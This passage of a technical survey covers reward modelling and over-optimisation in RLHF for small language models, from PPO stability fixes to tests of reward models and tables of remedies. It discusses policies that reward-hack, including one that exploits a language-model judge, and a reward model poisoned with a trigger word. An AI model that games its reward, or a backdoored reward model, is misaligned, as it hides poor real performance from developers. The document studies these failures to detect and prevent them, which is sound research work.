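- In models below 200 million parameters, bf16 arithmetic sometimes made the probability ratios in the PPO update exceed a million. They switched all PPO computations to 32 bits.
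- Extreme rewards drove the policy to incoherent text. They whitened the rewards, clipped them at three standard deviations, skipped any mini-batch with an average ratio above 5, and restored the previous weights whenever an update produced invalid numbers.

The frozen adapters are the easiest problem to miss, because the policy appears to be training stably. Comparing a few adapter weights before and after the first update catches it. The bf16 explanation seems incomplete, because rounding a single token's log-probability near −10 changes its ratio by about 6% at most. A ratio of a million requires a larger source of error, such as sums over long texts or errors that build up inside the network. Using 32 bits is still sensible, since it takes little memory at this size.

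With the fixes in place, all fifteen runs finished. The table shows the four statistically significant changes in the average reward-model score.

| Model | Text | Change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Stories | +1.36 | 0.61 to 2.10 |
| SmolLM2-360M | Stories | +0.72 | 0.32 to 1.13 |
| SmolLM2-360M | Encyclopaedia | +0.27 | 0.04 to 0.50 |
| Pythia-410M | Encyclopaedia | −1.04 | not given ($p < 0.001$) |

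The smallest of the three gains would not be significant after correcting for fifteen tests. The score fell in eight configurations, including all five on news articles, although most of these changes were within the noise. These results are weak even by the easiest standard, because PPO was directly maximising the score. Training lasted only 250 steps of 32 samples each.

The paper's win rates, at most 59.9%, come from a formula applied to the means and spreads of the reward model's scores. No person or independent judge compared the texts. The training labels were also synthetic, with an original passage as the preferred text and, as the rejected one, a text that was cut off halfway, had its sentences shuffled, or belonged to a different prompt. A high score therefore means mainly that a text doesn't appear truncated, shuffled or mismatched to its prompt.

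The starting scores also show that a reward model's offset is arbitrary. On the same stories, the 70-million-parameter model averaged 6.6 under its reward model, and the 160-million-parameter model averaged −8.5 under its own. Whitening the rewards removes most of this offset before it reaches the PPO critic.

Haque and colleagues propose that PPO helps at this scale only if the starting model writes fluently, with a perplexity below 20, and the reward signal is informative. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. All five configurations that gained more than 0.2 started below that limit, but so did three that did not improve, all on news articles. An uninformative reward could explain those three results. The evaluation doesn't include the reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs, so this part of the hypothesis is untested.

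The ablation covers only the 70-million-parameter model on stories. The run without any fixes didn't change the policy. The run with unfrozen adapters failed in its first mini-batch, but it also had no reference model, so the cause of the failure is unclear. With the full set of fixes, training finished, but PPO brought no improvement in this configuration. The fixes are worth copying because they are simple and add little overhead, but their separate effects are unknown.

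### Refitting the reward model as the policy moves

Whitening and clipping don't help a reward model judge unfamiliar outputs. Refitting it on the policy's current outputs might. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the gain from dividing a run into $k$ stages, with a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is higher by

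$$b\,d\,\log k$$

Each doubling of the number of stages therefore adds the same amount, $0.69\,bd$, so the benefit per refit shrinks quickly. The simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* fit this pattern. The prediction assumes new labels at every stage, and collecting them is usually the expensive part.

The method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, called R2M, needs no new labels. Its reward model receives the text and, through an attention layer, the policy's hidden states. After each policy update, R2M treats the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. It then trains only the attention layer and the output layer on these pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss and a second term that sharpens the differences within each group of answers.

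These labels repeat the reward model's mistakes, as the pseudo-labels in SURF do. The policy's hidden states are the only new information that could correct those mistakes.

The dialogue results are still good, but they come from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which is much larger than the small models this report covers. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for policies trained with RLOO, and win rates for a separate summarisation task.

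| Reward model | Dialogue, 3-billion policy | Dialogue, 8-billion policy | Summaries, 2.8-billion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 21.9% | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Trained further on preference data, then frozen | 22.8% | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Only the output layer refitted | 23.2% | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 24.8% | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Refitting the output layer on the model's own rankings improved the score slightly in dialogue but lowered it by eight points in summarisation. R2M did better in both, so the hidden states seem to help. Replacing them with random noise removed the benefit, which supports this.

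Part of the gain may still come from the scale of the rewards. When the reward model trains on its own rankings, its margins widen, which weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward at a fixed $\beta$. The R2M policies did move further from their starting point and receive higher rewards. A comparison with the frozen reward model at a lower $\beta$ would show how much of the gain comes from scale. For small reward models, a reasonable approach is to label a few hundred of the policy's current answers, refit the reward model, and rescale the new scores to match the old mean and spread before training continues.

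### Changing the policy update instead

Two recent methods change how policy training uses the reward model's scores without changing the reward model itself. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the advantage, which is an answer's score minus the average score for its group. If the advantage has the wrong sign, the update pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

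They ask how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip that sign. Write $h_j$ for the hidden state of answer $j$ and $\bar h$ for the group's average. The advantage is $A_j = w\cdot(h_j - \bar h)$, and changing the weights $w$ by a vector of length $\epsilon$ can change it by at most $\epsilon\,\|h_j - \bar h\|$. The smallest change that flips the sign therefore has length

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}$$

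SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.5, and their hidden states are 2 and 10 away from the average. Their values of $\Delta_j$ are 0.25 and 0.05. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the method multiplies the first advantage by 0.6 and the second by −1. A negative multiplier reverses the update, which happens for the least reliable answers. The method sets $\epsilon$ from the values of $\Delta_j$ in each batch, so doubling all the scores doesn't change the multipliers.

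Ono and colleagues tested SignCert-PO on summarisation and general instructions, using Pythia and Qwen2.5 models and a gold reward model. They report that it had the highest win rate in most settings, including against an ensemble with a variance penalty and against BSPO, which changes how the reward model is trained. This is encouraging because SignCert-PO needs only one reward model and does not need that model's training data. The main baselines do not include GRM or InfoRM, which have some of the strongest policy results among methods that use a single reward model.

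The formula also shows that SignCert-PO will miss errors that the reward model has learned confidently. $\Delta_j$ equals the length of $w$ times the absolute cosine of the angle between $w$ and $h_j - \bar h$, so it is large when an answer differs from the others mainly along $w$, the direction that the reward model rewards. If the reward model has learned a strong but mistaken preference for lists, SignCert-PO will treat a list as reliable.

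Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead try to keep the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward. If two answers are nearly the same, their true rewards should be close, so a large difference in their scores suggests that the reward model is wrong about at least one of them. The method subtracts a penalty from the objective $J$, the policy's average score:

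$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

where $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights. The penalty favours regions where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward. To estimate its gradient, the method computes the policy gradient twice, the second time after a small step along the first, so each update takes noticeably more computation.

The theory assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which doesn't describe text. It also doesn't cover regions where the reward is flat and wrong, so the experiments are better evidence. Ackermann and colleagues report that, when training on a reward model, the gradient penalty gave higher GPT-judged win rates than a KL penalty. They also report less exploitation of a language-model judge in mathematics. In one run, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, and the gradient norm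 rose as the true reward collapsed. Most training code already logs the gradient norm, so it is worth watching for a sudden rise even without the gradient penalty.

This method is in some tension with the theorem of Razin and colleagues that a small initial gradient means slow learning. A large $\gamma$ could hold the policy in a region where its answers all get nearly the same reward. It could also favour a policy that always gives the same answer, since such a policy has no reward variance and therefore almost no gradient. When using gradient regularisation, it is worth monitoring the variety of the policy's answers as well as its reward.

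## Testing a reward model before relying on it

Tests that need little compute catch many faults before a policy training run, but passing one test is weak evidence that a model will pass the next. The table lists the tests roughly in order of the compute they need.

| Test | What it takes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss and accuracy | Labelled pairs kept out of training | Mistakes that the held-out labels contain too |
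| Calibration | The same pairs | A useless ranking, since a model that gives every pair a probability of 50% is well calibrated |
| Spread of scores | Several answers to each prompt, without labels | Whether the better answers get the higher scores |
| Agreement between seeds | At least one extra reward model | Errors that every seed makes |
| Unseen prompts and unseen sources of answers | New labels | Outputs that appear only after policy training |
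| Rewording | Rewritten copies of labelled pairs | Errors that have nothing to do with wording |
| Best-of-n with a gold reward | Many answers per prompt and a trusted judge | Badly scaled scores, and outputs that the starting model almost never produces |
| Relearning | At least one full policy run | Errors that a stronger policy or another algorithm would find |

### Held-out accuracy and sampling error

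Pairs that share a prompt or an answer should be kept together, either in the training data or in the held-out data. Otherwise the reward model can do well on held-out pairs by memorising answers from the training data.

If the true accuracy is $p$, the accuracy measured on $n$ pairs has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For an accuracy of 70% on 500 pairs, that is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} = 0.0205$$

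or about 2 points, so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere between 66% and 74%.

Suppose a regulariser raises accuracy on those 500 pairs from 70% to 72%, a net gain of 10 pairs. Both models were tested on the same pairs, so only the pairs where they disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on 100, the regularised model is right on 55 of these and the plain one on 45. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time, so the gain may well be noise. With 2,000 pairs and the same rate of disagreement, a 2-point gain would be two standard errors, which is reasonable evidence of a real difference.

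A larger test set doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Averaging five seeds per method lowers this to 0.6. Adding seeds doesn't, however, reduce the error from testing on only 500 labelled pairs, because every seed is tested on the same pairs.

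Reward models trained with different seeds can behave differently even when their accuracies are close. In the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, reward models whose accuracies differed by a fraction of a point often chose different summaries. The whole experiment therefore needs repeating with several seeds, including the policy run if the claim is about policies.

### Calibration and spread

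A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often outputs win. For example, outputs given an 80% chance of winning should win 80% of the time. Developers can check this by grouping held-out pairs by the probability the model assigns to the higher-scoring output, then comparing the average probability in each group with the share of pairs in which that output won.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of about 0.9 to the response it scores higher in each of 100 pairs, but that response is the correct choice in only 75. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a margin of 2.2, and 0.75 to a margin of 1.1, so the scores are about twice as widely spread as they should be. The rescaling described under early stopping corrects this. With 100 pairs, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points, so small deviations are weak evidence of miscalibration. Checking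 each kind of prompt separately can reveal opposite errors that a single divisor would hide, such as overconfidence on mathematics and underconfidence on chat.

Even an accurate model can give the policy's typical answers nearly equal scores, so the spread needs its own check. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes one such check. Each of its 102 "Ties" prompts has several equally good answers, as when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. A reward model earns credit for scoring every correct answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gap between correct and wrong answers larger than the spread among the correct ones. If the correct colours score between 4 and 5 and the best wrong answer scores 3.5, the ranking is perfect, but the gap is only 0.5 while the spread is 1. Training on these scores would push a policy more strongly towards one correct colour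 over the others than away from the wrong answer.

### Other seeds and unfamiliar answers

Agreement between reward models trained with different seeds can be measured without labels. Eisenstein and colleagues took several answers to each prompt and counted how often the models gave the same one the highest score. The answers should come from the policy, not from the held-out pairs.

Measuring accuracy on unfamiliar data requires new labels, and it helps to vary the prompts and the source of the answers separately, as Hong and colleagues did. If the labelling budget covers only one of these tests, it is probably most useful to label comparisons between the current policy's own answers, since the reward model will have to score those.

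### Preferences that flip under rewording

A flip is a correct ranking that reverses when the wording changes but people's preference does not. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* used three kinds of change to cause flips. In the first, GPT-4o paraphrased the words to which the score was most sensitive, for up to 15 rounds, until the ranking flipped. The second added a warning to the end of the better answer and an endorsement to the end of the worse one. The third inserted a trigger word into the prompt, to test a reward model that had been deliberately poisoned during training.

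The table gives the percentage of initially correct pairs that flipped. All four models have 4 to 8 billion parameters, so they are above the small range.

| Reward model | Harmlessness, paraphrase | Harmlessness, added phrases | TruthfulQA, paraphrase | TruthfulQA, added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion | 41.0 | 36.0 | 63.1 | 85.0 |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 37.8 | 33.1 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
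| Beaver, 7 billion | 53.2 | 76.0 | 60.0 | 99.4 |
| Poisoned model, 7 billion | 30.7 | 26.6 | 27.7 | 23.9 |

These rates come from a deliberate search, so they show how often a flip is possible, not how often a random paraphrase causes one. The TruthfulQA rates need more caution. Before any rewording, the first three models ranked only 14% to 28% of those pairs correctly, far worse than guessing. The few pairs they got right may have had small margins, which are easy to reverse. The added phrases may also change which answer people prefer, since a false warning makes a correct answer worse.

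The poisoned model had the highest initial accuracy on both data sets and the lowest flip rates for ordinary rewording. But the trigger word flipped its ranking of 92.5% of the harmlessness pairs and 96.9% of the TruthfulQA pairs that it had ranked correctly. A held-out test without the trigger would not reveal such a fault, which matters to anyone who downloads a reward model from a public repository.

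To detect flips, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a much longer vector $z$, here with 16,384 entries, and then reconstructs $h$ from it:

$$z = \max(0,\, W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of $z$. The penalty keeps most entries at zero for any given token, so each entry tends to respond to one recognisable pattern, whereas an ordinary hidden state mixes many patterns in every entry. (The experiments used a variant that separates the decision to activate an entry from its size.)

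The researchers averaged $z$ over the tokens of each answer and took the absolute difference between the two answers. They then trained a small classifier to tell flipped pairs from original ones. For paraphrases of the harmlessness pairs, it was right 92% to 95% of the time. With ordinary hidden states instead of $z$, it was right 51% to 56% of the time, close to chance.

That comparison probably overstates what sparsity contributes. The autoencoder applies its nonlinear step to every token before averaging, while the ordinary hidden states lose detail when averaged. Applying an untrained nonlinear layer to every token would be a useful control. The classifier may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style, because it was comparing rewritten pairs that flipped with pairs nobody had rewritten. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead, its accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model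 fell from 94.6% to 72.5%. For added phrases with new wording, accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.1%.

The paper also tests two ways to repair the scores without retraining the reward model. One suppresses the 200 entries of $z$ that rewording raises most, and the other learns a correction to the score from all the entries. On the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, the learned correction restored 81.3% of the harmlessness pairs flipped by added phrases, but only 20.5% of those flipped by paraphrase. It also broke 4% to 6% of the original pairs. With the correction, the model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed within a percentage point of the original 87.0%, while suppression lowered it to about 81%. On the 4-billion-parameter model, suppression lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy from 83.0% to below 60%.

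The learned correction looks safe to add, but it does little against paraphrases, and nobody has tested whether it improves a trained policy. A simpler check for a small reward model is to paraphrase each of a few hundred labelled pairs once and count how often the model's ranking flips. Recording the margins as well distinguishes flips in near ties from flips in pairs the model had ranked confidently.

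### Best-of-n with a gold reward

A best-of-n test shows whether stricter selection by the reward model keeps improving the outputs. The tester draws, say, 64 answers to each prompt and scores them all with both the reward model and the gold reward. For each smaller $n$, the tester takes random subsets of that size and averages the gold scores of the answers that the reward model ranks highest in each subset. The same 64 answers can be reused for every $n$. A gold score that levels off or falls as $n$ grows is an early sign of over-optimisation.

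The gold reward should not come from the reward model's own training data, or it may share the reward model's mistakes. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answers. Best-of-64 reaches a KL divergence of only 3.2, and reinforcement learning often goes well past that.

Malik and colleagues used checkable tasks of this kind, along with some open-ended ones, to find out whether a benchmark could replace the test. They scored 113 reward models on the 1,865 prompts of RewardBench 2, most of which are unpublished questions from real users. Each reward model then chose among 16 answers by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on seven other tasks. Average benchmark accuracy correlated with average performance on those tasks at 0.87. For best-of-n, a broad benchmark is therefore a fairly good substitute for the test, at least across models that vary this much in quality.

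### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

Accuracy predicts much less about the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues also trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO against 17 of the reward models. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and 60.3 after DPO on the same preference data. PPO reached about the same average as DPO with every reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark, provided the reward model suited the policy. Below that range, a low score somewhat predicted a poor result.

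Reward models that were mismatched with the policy, including some with top benchmark scores, produced much worse results. A reward model was mismatched if it started from a different branch of the Llama family than the policy, or if it was trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO. Differences in reward scale might explain part of the gap, since models with different origins may need different KL coefficients. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with mismatched base models at a coefficient of 0.0325 instead of 0.05 and found the same gap, but that is a narrow range if the scales differ several-fold. They advise using the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model with one's own base model and prompts, instead of downloading the finished model.

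The older RewardBench was a worse predictor of policy quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies after RLHF.

Some errors in a reward model do no harm, which is one reason accuracy predicts so little. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) work this out for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each output. That number grows at a rate equal to the output's probability times how far its reward exceeds the policy's average. An output that the policy almost never produces therefore barely affects training, whatever its score. An output scored below the average usually loses probability, so exactly how far below hardly matters.

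They also found, more surprisingly, that an error in the reward model can help. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The mediocre output's logit grows at a rate of 0.37 and the best output's at 0.014, so the policy quickly shifts towards the mediocre output and can stay there for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1 prevents this.

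Based on this, Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy, which, unlike ordinary accuracy, does not count a misranked pair as an error if the worse answer scores below the policy's average for that prompt. For example, if the policy averages 2.0, the better answer scores 1.0 and the worse one scores 1.5, training will normally make both less likely. This measure is too lenient if the better answer was the best one available, because training then discourages that answer.

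They tested both measures with 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, averaging three RLOO runs for each combination. Ordinary accuracy predicted the gain in gold reward poorly, even when they measured it on the prompts used for policy training. Harm-aware accuracy was usually better, but its rank correlation with the gain also stayed below 0.4. With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 before chance is unlikely to explain it. The weak correlations across four policies are good evidence that accuracy is a poor guide, but the advantage of harm-aware accuracy is still tentative.

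*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026), the newest study of the question, found cases where the more accurate reward model produced the worse policy. The study trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two stories. These judges write a verdict instead of scoring each story, some immediately and others after reasoning in writing. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the labels. The policies were trained with online DPO, which repeatedly samples two stories from the current policy and makes the one the judge chooses more likely.

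The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced better policies according to the gold judge. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained on the immediate judge peaked at an Elo rating of 961, against 803 for the one trained on the reasoning judge. On the usual Elo scale, that difference means winning about 71% of direct comparisons. The policy trained on the reasoning judge then fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 reached with a reasoning judge that had no special training. In some cases, an earlier and less accurate checkpoint of a reasoning judge produced a better policy than the final checkpoint.

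The gold judge, like the immediate judges, answered without reasoning first and had the same kind of training, so it may share their biases and favour policies trained with them. Raychev and colleagues say that a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive, and that the two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned. The reversal is therefore less certain than the seven-to-one count suggests, and it may not carry over to models that output scores.

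For another set of judges that write out their reasons, *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.37 between accuracy and policy performance. A score that also required sound reasons had a correlation of 0.95 with policy performance. The accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, a narrow range that lowers the correlation. But people most want a benchmark when they are choosing between good models like these.

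Accuracy is therefore most useful for ruling out bad reward models. Short policy runs with two or three of the remaining models are better evidence for choosing among them, as long as the KL coefficient suits each model's reward scale.

### The relearning test

In control tasks, a policy's good behaviour may depend heavily on the sequence of rewards it received as the reward model was refitted, so training on the final model alone may not reproduce it. The relearning test checks this by freezing the final model, training a new policy on it from random weights, and measuring the new policy's true reward.

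McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) devote *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* to this relearning test. They concede that someone who needs only the original policy can discard the reward model. The test matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward, for instance with a different algorithm or a more capable policy. For text, policy training normally starts with a frozen reward model, so an ordinary policy run is already close to a relearning test.

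Their continuous-control experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. The reward network had two layers of 256 units and was trained on 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips. The labels were simulated by sampling from the Bradley-Terry model, so some were wrong. The researchers collected labels in 50 rounds and varied only how long the original policy trained between rounds, from 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round (1 million to 8 million in total). At each setting, they trained ten reward models and then five new policies on each.

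Longer training gave better original policies but worse new ones. With 8 million steps, most of the clips used for comparisons showed a robot that already ran well, while with 1 million they covered bad, middling and good running more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfitted to good running and gave poor guidance to an untrained policy. Varying the mix of clips while holding the training time fixed would test this directly. The 50 new policies at each setting also share ten reward models, so they are weaker evidence than 50 independent results would be.

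The tabular experiment used a 20-by-20 grid, divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. The reward network had two layers of 32 units and learned from 2,500 comparisons. The researchers computed the near-optimal policy for each learned reward instead of training a new policy by trial and error, so unlucky policy training could not cause a failure.

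With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, earning a true reward near zero. McKinney and colleagues don't give an overall failure rate. With the average of five networks, the new policies from all 20 seeds did at least as well as their originals, though no failures in 20 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The original policies were about equally good with one network or five, so evaluating only those policies would have missed the ensemble's benefit.

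The failures came from the outside room. The original policies rarely went there, so few comparisons covered it, and some of its cells got very high scores by chance. A new policy that maximises the learned reward goes straight to those cells. Averaging the scores of several networks reduces these chance errors. If the errors in 200 cells are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the largest is about 2.7 on average with one network and 1.2 with five.

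On a smaller grid, where the agent only had to reach a corner, training the original policy for longer did not hurt new ones. McKinney and colleagues also measured EPIC distance there, which compares a learned reward function with the true one after removing differences that can't affect the best policy. The distance grew with longer training even though the new policies stayed good, so a growing distance doesn't necessarily mean that new policies will be worse. Both environments have simple rewards, and McKinney and colleagues warn that ensembles and shorter training may not be the right remedies on larger problems.

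When a new policy fails, its score on the learned reward helps find the cause. If the policy behaves badly but scores high, the reward model is wrong about that behaviour. If the score is also low, the policy never found behaviour that the reward model scores highly, and the training settings may be at fault. In a simulator, a control run on the true reward with the same settings can check this. With human preferences there is no true reward, but people can compare clips of the new policy with clips of the original.

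### From symptom to remedy

A policy can earn a very high learned reward while performing very badly on the real task, so the training score alone can be misleading. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies using reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. The scores rose above 0.9, but the policies solved fewer than 4% of the problems.

The remedies below are the ones to try first, because they are cheap or because the evidence for them is strongest.

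| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss rises while accuracy stays flat | The margins have outgrown the model's accuracy | Choose the checkpoint by accuracy, then divide the scores by the constant that minimises held-out loss |
| Held-out accuracy falls while training loss keeps falling | The network is memorising labels | Stop earlier, then add regularisation or relabel doubtful pairs |
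| All scores drift up or down together | The loss leaves the offset free | Subtract the mean on a fixed reference set, or add a small centring penalty |
| Loss stays near 0.69 from the start | Unsuitable learning rate, weights stored only in bf16, or a score read at the wrong token | Check that the network can fit 50 pairs perfectly |
| Seeds have equal accuracy but pick different outputs | The comparisons leave much of the reward undetermined | Average three to five networks and label the pairs on which they disagree |
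| Accuracy drops on answers from new models | The training answers came from too few sources | Add comparisons between the policy's own answers |
| Harmless rewording flips confident rankings | The score depends on surface features | Add reworded copies of training pairs with their original labels |
| Policy barely changes | Scores too close together, too strong a KL penalty, or frozen adapters | Check that the weights move, then measure the spread within each prompt |
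| Training score rises while gold reward falls | Over-optimisation | Return to the checkpoint with the best gold reward, then label the policy's recent outputs and refit |
| Control policy ends its episodes early | The average step has a negative score | Make all episodes equally long |
| New policy behaves badly but scores highly on the frozen reward | High scores for behaviour that the comparisons don't cover | Add clips from random and early policies, and average several networks |
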